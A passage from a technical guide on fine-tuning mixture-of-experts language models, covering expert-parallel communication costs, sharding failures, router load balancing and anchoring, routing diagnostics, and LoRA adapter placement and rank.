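At 40 GB/s, moving 54 GB takes 1.35 seconds, or 2.7 seconds for both passes. The arithmetic for the same 4,096 tokens takes about 2.3 seconds on an H100 running at 40% of its peak. A naive set-up could therefore spend more time moving tokens than processing them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a similar ratio of computation to communication, about 1:1, for DeepSeek's training.

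NVIDIA measured the time for one dispatch with vectors of DeepSeek-V3's width, 4,096-token sequences and 256 experts:

| GPUs sharing the experts | H100, standard all-to-all | H100, HybridEP | GB200, standard all-to-all | GB200, HybridEP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.3 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 16 | 5.8 ms | 1.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 0.6 ms |
| 32 | 8.1 ms | 3.1 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.6 ms |
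| 64 | 9.2 ms | 4.6 ms | 0.9 ms | 0.7 ms |

On H100s, the standard exchange takes more than four times as long with 16 GPUs as with 8, because 16 GPUs don't fit in one server. On GB200s, the time hardly rises, because NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs in those machines. NVIDIA reports that, before any optimization, the exchanges take around 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on GB200s and 40–60% on H100s.

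HybridEP, NVIDIA's exchange software, saves time by not sending duplicates over the slow network between servers. If three of a token's experts are in the same remote server, it sends the vector there once and makes the remaining copies over NVLink. DeepSeek's DeepEP works on the same principle. Traffic over the slow network therefore depends on how many remote servers hold a token's experts, rather than the number of experts it uses.

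DeepSeek designed its model to limit traffic over the slow network between servers. It divided the 256 routed experts into eight groups of 32, placed each group on one server, and restricted the router so that a token's eight experts come from at most four groups. Each token therefore crosses the slow network at most four times, rather than up to eight. The restriction is part of the model, so it carries over to fine-tuning, but it only saves traffic if the new layout also keeps each group on one server. Adding such a limit to a model trained without one would change which experts its tokens use.

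The GPU can overlap the remaining traffic with computation by working on one small batch while the tokens of another are in transit. NVIDIA found that without overlap, communication took 30–40% of each DeepSeek-V3 step on H100s, even with an efficient exchange. Overlap reduced this to under 5%. However, overlap requires several batches in progress at once, which a small fine-tuning run may not have.

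Spreading the experts across more GPUs can reduce throughput even inside one server. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* reports that throughput fell 30%, from 6,599 to 4,624 tokens per second, when the team went from 2-way to 4-way expert parallelism. Several of DeepEP's communication routines slowed down, and the worst one's share of GPU time rose from 19% to 38%. The team traced the problem to DeepEP's launch settings, which double the work for each block of GPU threads when the number of GPUs doubles. It's worth timing a few degrees of expert parallelism before a long run.

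### Why the busiest GPU sets the pace

No GPU can finish an MoE layer until the experts have returned outputs for all of its tokens. In the 64-GPU example, each GPU receives 32,768 token vectors on average. If one GPU receives twice that many because it holds popular experts, its expert computation takes about twice as long and the other 63 wait. It also has to store twice as many activations for that layer, so a run that fits comfortably in memory at the average load can still crash.

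NVIDIA forced the router to spread tokens evenly in its throughput benchmarks, so throughput on real data will usually be lower than the 1,412 tokens per second per H100 it reports for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSpeed's *AutoEP (Automatic Expert Parallelism)* gives a more realistic measurement, using routing recorded during training on 16 H100s in two servers. The standard exchanges took about 100 ms per step in total, rising to 116 ms when routing was most uneven. DeepEP took 48 ms and did not slow down when routing was uneven. For a Qwen3.5 model, switching to DeepEP shortened the full training step from 325 to 266 ms. A better exchange doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for an overloaded expert to compute, but NVIDIA's software can temporarily copy popular experts to other GPUs to shorten that wait. Uneven load also makes reinforcement learning less efficient.

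### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Large runs usually combine expert parallelism with other methods, since it does nothing to divide the attention layers.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies by its part, and the GPUs then combine their partial results. This suits large attention matrices but cuts small experts into pieces too small to compute efficiently. On Mixtral, an older model with eight experts per layer, NVIDIA got better performance from 8-way expert parallelism than from 4-way expert parallelism combined with 2-way tensor parallelism. DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism because the method needs so much bandwidth.

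Pipeline parallelism puts consecutive layers on different groups of GPUs. A token's vector moves to the next group only after passing through all of the current group's layers, so this method is well suited to slow links. The drawback is that later groups sit idle until the first batch reaches them. Because the backward pass runs from the last group to the first, they also finish early and wait for the earlier groups. DeepSeek trained V3 with a 16-stage pipeline and 64-way expert parallelism.

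Some software ties these settings together, which increases the number of GPUs required. Splitting long sequences eight ways for attention and the experts eight ways can then require 64 GPUs, even though the same eight GPUs could do both jobs in turn. NVIDIA's software now lets attention and expert layers use separate layouts on the same GPUs, which reduces the minimum to eight.

### The Vector Institute's five failures

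In July 2026, ElKady and colleagues described what happened when they tried to fine-tune Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B on four A100s with 80 GB each. The model has 35.26 billion parameters, with 48 MoE layers of 128 experts each in its main language component. Its 16-bit weights take 70.5 GB. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need 564 GB, far more than the 320 GB available, but LoRA looks feasible, since perfect sharding would put less than 18 GB of frozen weights on each GPU. They tried five sharding configurations, and all of them failed:

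| Configuration | What went wrong | Peak memory per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZeRO-2, 16-bit | Ran out of memory while allocating 14 MiB for activations | 78.56 GiB |
| FSDP, full sharding | Full model footprint on every GPU | 77.99 GiB |
| FSDP, gradients and optimizer only | Full model footprint on every GPU | 77.99 GiB |
| ZeRO-3, 16-bit | Crashed while loading the model | none reported |
| ZeRO-3 with 4-bit weights | Crashed in the optimizer | none reported |

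The loading crash came from a conflict between Hugging Face's loader and DeepSpeed. The loader first builds the model without its weights and fills them in later, but DeepSpeed tried to copy the weights before they were there. In the 4-bit run, DeepSpeed split the compressed weights and discarded the information needed to decode them.

The team then tried expert parallelism with DeepSpeed. A single MoE layer and a full 48-layer forward pass both ran, but the pretrained weights wouldn't load. DeepSpeed's MoE layer named experts differently from the Hugging Face version and returned results in a different form. The team would have had to write a converter for many gigabytes of weights and patch the forward pass, which was too much work for the project.

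They finally succeeded with a much simpler layout. They divided the 48 layers among the four GPUs, keeping each layer and all its experts on a single GPU, so no layer had to be gathered. Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits reduced the reported peak from 70.5 GB to 17.85 GB. They also used a memory-saving version of attention and computed output scores only for the answer tokens. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, limiting the scores to the answer cut their memory from 23.3 GB to 0.3 GB. The peak fell to 15.6 GB with 16 video frames and reached 60.06 GB with 128. Without any one of the three measures, the run ran out of memory.

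This layout is easy to set up but slow. Each batch passes through the GPUs in turn, so without pipelining only one GPU works at a time. The model takes only about 18 GB at 4 bits, so for short inputs it would probably be faster to put a complete copy on each GPU and train on four sets of examples at once.

### Can sharding work with MoE models?

ElKady and colleagues conclude that data-dependent routing is "fundamentally incompatible" with gathering weights on demand. Their results don't support a claim that strong.

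Four of the five failures have other explanations. ZeRO-2 keeps all the weights on every GPU by design, and the partial FSDP setting keeps them there from the forward pass until the backward pass. A dense model with 35 billion parameters would have had the same problem. The two ZeRO-3 runs crashed because of software faults unrelated to routing.

ElKady and colleagues say the run with full FSDP sharding failed because FSDP had to gather all 128 experts before routing. But those are the experts of one layer and take up only about 1.2 GB, so gathering them can't fill an 80 GB card unless the software also keeps the other layers in memory. More likely, each GPU loaded the whole model before FSDP divided it, or FSDP treated the whole model as a single unit. The partial FSDP run had exactly the same peak memory use, which would make sense if full sharding never took effect.

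Routing did break ZeRO-3 in the past, in a different way. DeepSpeed's *Add API to set a module as a leaf node*, a note on a code change, explains that ZeRO-3 failed on MoE models because the order in which modules run can change with every pass. If each expert is treated as a separate module, a GPU gathers an expert's weights only when one of its tokens needs them, but every GPU has to take part in a gather. When one GPU's tokens are routed to expert 5 and another's aren't, the first GPU waits for a slice that the second never sends, and training hangs. DeepSpeed's *Delay reduce-scatter for ZeRO3 leaf modules* describes a similar problem with gradients, where only the GPUs that had used an expert tried to combine its gradients.

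The fix was to treat the whole MoE block as one unit, gathering all its experts and combining all their gradients together. According to DeepSpeed's *Improve leaf module interface*, this now happens automatically for common model classes, including Mixtral, Qwen2 and Qwen3. Other architectures may need the setting by hand. In *Issues with Fine Tuning*, forum user rirv938 reported that a Qwen model hung on the first training step with both ZeRO-3 and FSDP. Nobody in the thread diagnosed the cause, but a hang on the first step is the expected symptom of this problem.

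Databricks and SkyPilot both have working examples of fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b with FSDP. Databricks uses LoRA with full sharding and gathers one layer at a time. SkyPilot does full fine-tuning on 32 GPUs, and its published log shows 14 of 32 steps completed in 29 minutes. The way gpt-oss stores its weights probably helps. Databricks' code addresses all the experts in a layer as a single block of parameters, so FSDP has no separate experts to gather in the wrong order.

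Sharding works with MoE models, but it's wasteful because every GPU has to gather every expert in a layer while each token uses only a few. ElKady and colleagues are right that expert parallelism suits large runs better, and the loading problem that kept them from using it is now easier to avoid. AutoEP finds the MoE layers in a Hugging Face model and replaces them with expert-parallel versions, without changes to the model's code. It lists support for Mixtral, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V2 and V3, and MiniMax-M3, but not Qwen3-Omni. NVIDIA's software also converts Hugging Face weights for runs that combine FSDP with expert parallelism.

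### Choosing a layout

**On one server,** LoRA needs no splitting if the frozen model fits on a single GPU, and the other GPUs can hold copies and process more examples. NVIDIA's *GPT-OSS Models* lists a one-GPU LoRA configuration for gpt-oss-20b. If the model doesn't fit, FSDP is a sensible default for a short run, because the links between GPUs are fast and FSDP works with standard Hugging Face code. Expert parallelism is worth the extra set-up for longer runs. NVIDIA's full fine-tuning configuration for gpt-oss-20b uses eight GPUs with 8-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism, which the software doesn't allow when experts are split.

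**On a few servers,** each server can hold a complete set of experts, split among its eight GPUs, to keep the all-to-all exchanges off the slower network between servers. With 128 experts per layer, each GPU holds 16. Four servers then hold four copies of each expert, and FSDP can shard those copies across the servers to save memory. If gathering weights between servers is too slow, NVIDIA recommends using pipeline parallelism across them instead. Plain FSDP is an option when simplicity matters more than speed, as in SkyPilot's four-server recipe.

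**On many servers,** the largest models may leave no choice but to spread the experts between servers. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tune Large MoE LLMs* gives tested layouts for several of them:

| Model | GPUs | Expert parallelism | Pipeline stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 64 H100s | 32-way | 2 |
| Step-3.5 Flash | 64 H100s | 32-way | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 256 H100s | 64-way | 4 |
| GLM-5 | 256 H100s | 64-way | 4 |

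In the 256-GPU layouts, each pipeline stage has 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens cross the slow network between servers in every MoE layer. These layouts most need an efficient exchange such as HybridEP and enough batches to overlap communication with computation. On machines with 72 GPUs connected by NVLink, the same 64-way split uses only fast links.

Before renting any of this hardware, a team can rule out layouts that won't fit in memory by emulating the distributed run on a single GPU with NVIDIA's training software. The emulation can't show how unevenly real tokens will load the experts.

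## Keeping the router healthy in supervised fine-tuning

Uneven routing can damage a model as well as slow its training. In router collapse, a few experts receive most of the tokens and the rest go unused, so much of the memory holds weights that do nothing. Developers work hard to prevent this in pretraining, when the router starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, the router already works, and the main risk is that training on a small, narrow dataset undoes what it has learned. Some measures that protect the router in pretraining increase this risk.

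### Why routers collapse

Routers collapse through a feedback loop. If one expert is slightly better than the others early on, the router sends it more tokens. The expert improves by training on them, so the router scores it higher still. *Raw-Routed Mixture of Adapters* (2026), a paper on models that forecast time series, works through the simplest case. A router gives expert 1 a weight of $p$ and expert 2 a weight of $1-p$, so the loss is $p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_2$. Each expert's loss falls at a rate proportional to its weight, and training moves $p$ towards whichever expert has the lower loss. A small early lead can therefore grow until $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

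A neglected expert recovers slowly. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses two experts where the neglected one has a steady advantage. Its recovery time is inversely proportional to its starting probability, so an expert at 0.1% takes about ten times as long as one at 1%. Top-$k$ selection makes the problem worse, because the ordinary training loss doesn't measure whether an expert outside the top $k$ would have done better.

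### How pretraining keeps the load even

The traditional remedy is a load-balancing loss, which developers add to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \, E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the share of selections that went to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gave it, and $\alpha$ is a small coefficient such as 0.001. With four experts and $\alpha$ left out, the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1.0 if every share and every average probability is 0.25. If the shares and the average probabilities are both 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is 4 × (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 2.08. The shares come from counts and have no gradient, so the loss acts through the probabilities. It pushes each expert's probability down in proportion to that expert's share, so in the second case it pushes seven times as hard on the busy expert as on any other.

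A low load-balancing loss doesn't guarantee balance. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that when the experts' average probabilities are equal, the loss is the same however unevenly the tokens are distributed. Suppose each token goes to one expert, and the router gives the four experts probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 for every token. Expert 1 then receives every token, but the loss is only 4 × 1 × 0.26 = 1.04.

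The balancing loss also competes with the ordinary loss and can make the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 therefore relies mainly on a different method, which gives each expert a bias $b_i$. Like the correction in Kimi K3's router, the bias affects which experts the router picks but not their gate weights. After every step, the training program adjusts the bias by a fixed amount $u$:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{E} - f_i\right)$$

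Each step lowers the bias of an expert that receives more than its fair share of $1/E$ by $u$, making it harder to choose, and raises the bias of one that receives less by the same amount. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) gives 0.001 as the usual value of $u$. If the router scores one expert 0.1 higher than another on every token, their biases have to end up about 0.1 apart to compensate. The gap between the biases changes by at most 0.002 per step, so the correction takes at least 50 steps. DeepSeek also keeps a small balancing loss that applies within each sequence.

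Kimi K3 calculates each expert's bias directly instead of adjusting it by a fixed step, which adapts slowly or oscillates. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called quantile balancing. For each token, it calculates how large a bias an expert would need to enter the top $k$. It then picks the bias that would give the expert its fair share of tokens, which is 1.8% in K3.

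Suppose an expert's fair share is a quarter of the tokens, and it would need biases of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 to receive each of eight tokens. Any bias between 0.2 and 0.4 gives it exactly two, which is its fair share. The next batch will be only approximately balanced, because the tokens are new and the other experts' biases have also changed. K3 estimates the right bias from a histogram pooled across GPUs. Moonshot AI says the method removes the need to tune a sensitive setting, the step size.

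### Why even balance is the wrong target for narrow data

Pretraining data covers many subjects, so it makes sense to use all the experts about equally. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only maths problems, and a pretrained router doesn't spread those evenly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Router Prior Bias* for Moonlight-16B-A3B, a small Moonshot model that picks 6 of 64 routed experts. By their figures, about 27% of its routing on maths would have to move to other experts to make the use even, and its routing on maths and on code differs by about 19%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the same number and size of experts, but its figures are only 7% and 4%. A balancing loss would therefore disturb some models much more than others.

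Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, found more direct evidence that tasks rely on particular experts. In each middle layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they picked the eight experts whose use rose most when the model solved maths problems, compared with general text. They did this in English, Chinese and Spanish, and measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between languages averaged 0.46. The overlap between maths and a general-knowledge test, both in English, was 0.05, slightly below the 0.07 expected by chance.

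This is compatible with the finding of ElKady and colleagues that topic made almost no difference in the early layers of Qwen3-Omni. They compared all the experts in use, while Deng and colleagues looked only at those with the largest increases. The two findings can both be true if most experts are used for every topic and a few are used more for one kind of task.

On a maths dataset, a balancing loss pushes tokens away from those few experts and towards less suitable ones. The bias methods do the same, and quantile balancing would probably do it fastest because it can make a large correction in one step. The biases are updated without gradients, so freezing the router's weights may not stop them from changing. Anyone fine-tuning such a model should check that the software also keeps the biases at their released values.

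### Freezing, anchoring or training freely

A fine-tuner can freeze the router, train it freely, train it with the pretraining balancing loss, or anchor it, which means training it with a gentle pull towards its original behaviour. Freezing is common in LoRA training. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a small specialised dataset could badly disrupt the pretrained routing. A fine-tuner can also put LoRA adapters on the router, but this raises separate questions.

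The simplest anchor adds a penalty for moving the router's weights $W_\ell$ in each layer $\ell$ away from their original values:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \operatorname{mean}_{\ell} \left\lVert W_\ell - W_\ell^{\text{orig}} \right\rVert^2$$

Lee and colleagues' own method, Router Prior Bias, adjusts the router's scores instead. Before training, they run the original model on every example and record each layer's average use of each expert, separately for the prompt and the answer. They take the logarithm of these averages, centre the values on zero and limit the extremes, then add them to the experts' scores during training. If the original model used one expert three times as much as another, the bias added to its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. The router still chooses experts separately for each token. They remove the bias for testing, so any benefit has to come from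 the trained weights.

They compared these methods with full fine-tuning on 20,000 maths examples, using five passes through the data and three random seeds for each run. On three maths benchmarks, Moonlight averaged 45.77 with Router Prior Bias, 31.91 with the balancing loss, and 29.44 with neither. The weight penalty reached 44.38, so it gave most of the benefit of the more complicated method. The original model scored about 27, so ordinary fine-tuning gained less than three points.

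The advantage shrinks or disappears in other settings. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks, which include maths, code and general knowledge:

| Model and training data | Trained freely | Balancing loss | Router Prior Bias | Weight penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonlight, 20,000 maths examples | 20.3 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| Moonlight, 20,000 coding examples | 33.3 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 39.4 |
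| Moonlight, 94,000 maths examples | 40.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20,000 maths examples | 57.0 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20,000 coding examples | 64.1 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 63.9 |

On Moonlight, anchoring beats free training by a wide margin with the smaller datasets, but by only one point with 94,000 examples from a different maths collection. On Qwen3, the differences on maths are within the noise, and free training does best on code. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell which property of a model predicts whether anchoring will help.

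The evidence against the balancing loss is stronger but still uneven. Training with the loss scores lower than Router Prior Bias in every row, though the gap is negligible for Qwen3 on code. Compared with free training, the loss lowers the score by nine points in one setting and makes little difference on Moonlight's smaller datasets.

The Moonlight comparison is harder to interpret because Moonlight comes with the bias method built in, and the paper mentions switching off the bias updates only for the Router Prior Bias runs. If the freely trained runs left those updates on, they still had some balancing.

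Lee and colleagues also tested a much stricter constraint, forcing all the tokens in a prompt or an answer to use the same experts during training. In single runs, the nine-benchmark average fell from 28.4 to 24.1 on maths and from 39.7 to 31.5 on code. They take this as a warning against enforcing the original routing too rigidly. But it is weak evidence about freezing the router, because a frozen router still chooses experts token by token, and they didn't test an ordinary frozen router.

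### What freezing does

Studies that did test freezing found small effects. In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) used their new benchmark, MoE-Bench, to compare nine freezing schedules on two small models, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE. Each schedule froze the router, the experts or nothing in each half of training. They trained the models on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

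Freezing the router gave similar accuracy to training everything on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. Freezing the experts for the second half of training was consistently worse. Qiu and colleagues recommend training everything for the first half and then freezing the router, which spread the load most evenly across OLMoE's experts. On DeepSeekMoE, though, this schedule came third for accuracy. For each model, all nine schedules scored within about one percentage point of each other, so the ranking isn't a strong reason to prefer any of them.

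*Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) compares frozen and trained routers on a search task. OLMo-MoE, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters to find relevant documents, scored 59.6 with a frozen router and 58.8 when the router's weights were trained alongside the adapters. Each setting was run only once, but the result agrees with earlier work cited in *MoE-RBench* (2024), in which freezing the router slightly improved results.

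A router with frozen weights can still pick different experts, because attention and the experts keep changing and so alter the vectors it receives. After maths training with Lee and colleagues' weight penalty, only 48% of Moonlight's expert choices matched the original model's, compared with 47% after training without it. A penalty isn't quite a freeze, but the result suggests that most of the change in routing came from elsewhere in the model.

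### Changing the routing on purpose

Sometimes the original routing is part of the problem. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found that models route languages differently in their early and late layers but more similarly in the middle ones. Deng and colleagues found that languages whose middle-layer routing differed more from English tended to have larger performance gaps. Their method, RA-MoE, tries to close those gaps during fine-tuning.

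One method starts with problems that the model solves in English but gets wrong in another language, such as Bengali. It records which experts the model used for the English version, then trains the model on the Bengali version with an extra loss that pulls the routing towards the English pattern. This loss applies only to the middle layers and treats all the experts outside the eight chosen for the task as a single group.

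Across 54 combinations of three models, three tasks and six languages, RA-MoE beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. The error bars cover repeated testing rather than repeated training, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance.

RA-MoE worked better when it aligned only selected experts in selected layers. On maths problems in Bengali, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 29.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 32.9 with RA-MoE. Aligning every expert in the chosen layers reduced the score to 31.5, and aligning every layer reduced it to 30.2.

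RA-MoE moves the routing away from its starting point and anchoring holds it there, but both can help. Each method pulls gently towards routing that the model learned in pretraining, which RA-MoE takes from a language in which the model performs better. A balancing loss instead pulls towards equal use of the experts, whatever the task.

For a small dataset or a LoRA run, a frozen router is a reasonable default because it is simple and, in these studies, led to little or no loss of accuracy. For full fine-tuning, the best choice seems to depend on the model and the data, so a frozen router, free training and the weight penalty are worth comparing in short trial runs. The balancing loss is best left out unless uneven load causes memory failures or long waits between GPUs, and even then its coefficient should be as small as possible.

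### What to log

Researchers should compare every routing measurement with the original model's, because that model may already route specialised data unevenly. Before training, they should run a fixed set of held-out text through it and save the experts chosen for each token in every layer. Lee and colleagues used about 5,000 tokens per subject. Repeating this at each checkpoint shows what training has changed.

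**Tokens per expert.** The most useful summary is the busiest expert's load divided by its fair share, along with the number of experts that receive no tokens. Both need logging for each layer, since an average can hide one bad layer. Hernanz describes this happening in the pretraining of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The busiest expert in the first MoE layer went from 4.8 to about 12 times its fair share, while the ratio in the median layer stayed near 1.2.

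The load on experts can look much more balanced over a whole training step than in one small batch. In the worst layer of a 7.5-billion-parameter model, Neitemeier and colleagues measured the busiest expert at 1.7 times its fair share over a step, but 6.4 times within a single batch on one group of GPUs. The whole-step figure shows whether experts are getting enough training, while the small-batch figure helps explain why GPUs wait or run out of memory.

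**Routing entropy.** This condenses all the shares in a layer into one number:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i \log_2 f_i$$

Four equally used experts give an entropy of 2 bits. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits. Since $2^{1.36}$ is about 2.6, the layer is about as spread out as one with 2.6 equally used experts.

Small changes in routing entropy are normal. When Qiu and colleagues trained OLMoE for 15 passes through their data, entropy rose early and then declined, but the first and last values differed by less than 0.04 bits. Both values correspond to about 50 of the model's 64 experts, so even this much repetition didn't make routing collapse. Lowering the router's learning rate made the balance across experts slightly worse, contrary to what they expected.

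Xu and colleagues point out that overall entropy can be good even when the router concentrates each token's probability on very few experts. If the router gives expert 1 a 99% probability for half the tokens and expert 2 a 99% probability for the rest, the two experts' totals are equal. Calculating the entropy of the router's probabilities for each token, then averaging across tokens, reveals this concentration. Low per-token entropy may reflect useful specialisation, but a sharp drop means that the router is becoming unlikely to send tokens to the other experts.

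**Overlap with the original routing** is the fraction of a token's $k$ experts that the original and fine-tuned models both choose, averaged over all tokens and layers. Moonlight chooses 6 of 64 experts, so two random choices would overlap by about 9%. Lee and colleagues measured 47–49% after free or anchored training and 39–42% with the balancing loss. An overlap of one half is therefore not a sign of failure.

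A higher overlap does not guarantee a better model. After training on code, the freely trained and Router Prior Bias versions of Moonlight both had an overlap of 48%, but the first scored 28.3 on coding tests and the second scored 41.4. Overlap works best as a warning of sudden changes, used alongside accuracy on the task and on a few unrelated tests.

In a healthy run on narrow data, the load may become somewhat more uneven at first and then level off. It is a bad sign if the busiest expert's share keeps growing while entropy falls and held-out accuracy stalls or drops, or if experts that the original model used on the same text stop receiving tokens. Router drift is a larger problem in reinforcement learning. In one extreme case, the MiMo-V2.6 team froze the router after one expert reached 16 times its fair share.

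In supervised fine-tuning, it also makes sense to go back to a checkpoint from before the change, freeze the router and its biases, and continue training. If the original model uses its experts just as unevenly on the same text, the training hasn't caused the problem, and it's better to fix the layout by copying the busy experts to more GPUs.

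## Where to put LoRA adapters

In a mixture-of-experts model, LoRA adapters can be attached to attention, some or all of the routed experts, any shared experts, and the router. The routed experts hold about 227 billion of Qwen3-235B's 235 billion weights, so adapters on attention alone leave about 97% of the model untouched. Adapting every expert covers those weights, but it adds far more trainable parameters, and each expert's adapter is trained on far fewer tokens than an attention adapter.

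### What each placement costs

For a matrix with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, an adapter has $m + n$ parameters per unit of rank. Qwen3-235B's published configuration specifies 94 layers and token vectors of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention has a query matrix (4,096 to 8,192), key and value matrices (4,096 to 512 each) and an output matrix (8,192 to 4,096). Over all the layers, that comes to

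$$94 \times (12{,}288 + 4{,}608 + 4{,}608 + 12{,}288) \approx 3.2 \text{ million.}$$

Each of the 128 experts in a layer has three matrices that connect 4,096 numbers with 1,536, so the experts need

$$94 \times 128 \times 3 \times (4{,}096 + 1{,}536) \approx 203 \text{ million.}$$

The last column of the table uses 16 bytes per adapter parameter.

| Adapters on | Per unit of rank | Rank 4 | Rank 32 | Memory at rank 32 |
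| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Router | 0.4M | 1.6M | 13M | 0.2 GB |
| Attention | 3.2M | 13M | 102M | 1.6 GB |
| 8 experts per layer | 12.7M | 51M | 407M | 6.5 GB |
| All 128 experts | 203M | 813M | 6,505M | 104 GB |

At equal rank, adapters on all the experts have 64 times as many parameters as adapters on attention. At rank 32, the expert adapters have 6.5 billion parameters, as many as a small dense model.

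Adapters on shared experts need few parameters and train on every token. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert in each of its 58 MoE layers, and adapting them all adds 1.6 million parameters per unit of rank, compared with 411 million for the routed experts. Qwen3-235B has no shared experts.

### Attention or experts?

The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later projects followed that advice. The best evidence against it is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025. The team fine-tuned a dense model, Llama-3.1-8B, and a sparse one, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with adapters on attention, on the feed-forward layers (the experts, in the sparse model), or on both. They tried a range of learning rates for each placement, so a badly chosen rate is unlikely to explain any difference between placements.

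In both models, attention-only adapters did clearly worse than feed-forward adapters, and adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones gave no gain. The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain the gap, because on Llama, rank-256 attention adapters (0.25 billion parameters) did worse than rank-128 feed-forward adapters (0.24 billion).

Attention-only training learned more slowly even on very small datasets, and a shortage of capacity doesn't explain that either. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that memorising a typical dataset takes at most about one bit per token, and cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. The 2.7-million-token job from the memory calculations would then need at most about 2.7 million bits, which even rank-1 attention adapters on Qwen3-235B could hold.

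The team's tentative explanation is that LoRA imitates full fine-tuning well only if it covers the layers with the most weights. Early in fine-tuning, how much training on one example improves the model's answer to another depends on how well the two examples' gradients line up. That alignment is a sum over all the trainable weights, so the layers with the most weights usually dominate it. In Qwen3-235B, the experts chosen for a single token hold about 14 billion weights and attention holds about 7 billion, so the experts have the larger share even counting only active weights.

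Later tests on smaller sparse models agree about the experts but disagree about attention. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, report averages over eight commonsense benchmarks and three runs:

| Adapters on | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 71.5 | 79.7 |
| All experts | 74.1 | 79.8 |
| Both | 75.1 | 80.5 |

The attention-only adapters had about a quarter to a third more parameters than the expert adapters but scored 2.7 points lower on OLMoE. On Qwen1.5-MoE the two were level. Using both gave the best score on each model, though it took more than twice as many parameters as the expert adapters alone.

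*HELLoRA* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit from attention. With adapters on only 8 of OLMoE's 64 experts per layer, the model scored 26.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Adding adapters to the router raised the score to 28.0%, and adding them to attention as well raised it to 29.5%. Attention adapters probably matter more when most experts have no adapter, or when the ranks are very low, as in Lee, Yun and colleagues' test. Since attention adapters add so few parameters, there is little reason to leave them out.

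Router adapters also add little overhead, but the case for them is weaker. In Wei and colleagues' test, the adapters helped with maths, made no difference on code, and slightly lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests. In *DR-LoRA* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), training the router alongside ordinary LoRA improved OLMoE's score by about one point. Other studies found little or no benefit. Training the router also makes any change in routing harder to interpret.

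### How much rank each expert needs

Thinking Machines Lab gave each expert its own adapter and divided the chosen rank by the number of active experts. Qwen3 models use eight experts per token, so a chosen rank of 32 means rank 32 on attention and rank 4 on each expert. For Qwen3-235B, this reduces the expert adapters from 6.5 billion parameters to 813 million and their memory from 104 GB to 13 GB.

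Under this rule, each of the eight experts that process a token has a rank-4 adapter, which can shift the expert's output in at most four independent directions. Together, the eight adapters can shift the layer's output in up to 32 directions, as many as a single rank-32 adapter on a dense layer. Giving each expert a rank-32 adapter would allow up to 256.

Thinking Machines Lab gives a slightly different reason, which is that dividing the rank keeps the ratio of adapter weights to original weights the same in the experts as elsewhere. This is only roughly true. In Qwen3-235B, rank-32 attention adapters are 1.5% as large as the matrices they modify, while rank-4 expert adapters are 0.36% as large. Without the division, expert adapters would have rank 32 and be 2.9% as large. The rule is best treated as a sensible starting point, especially since the team didn't report trying other divisors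 and lists the choice of MoE adapters among its open questions.

Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation for the widely used PEFT library, cites the same work but divides the nominal rank by the total number of experts, with a minimum of 1. For Qwen3-235B at a nominal rank of 32, this gives every expert rank 1. Both versions are used under the same name, so a paper should state each expert's actual rank.

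### Fewer tokens for each adapter

An attention adapter learns from every token in the dataset. An expert's adapter learns only from the tokens that the router sends to that expert. With $D$ tokens, $E$ experts and $k$ chosen per token, the average is

$$\text{tokens per expert} = D \times \frac{k}{E}$$

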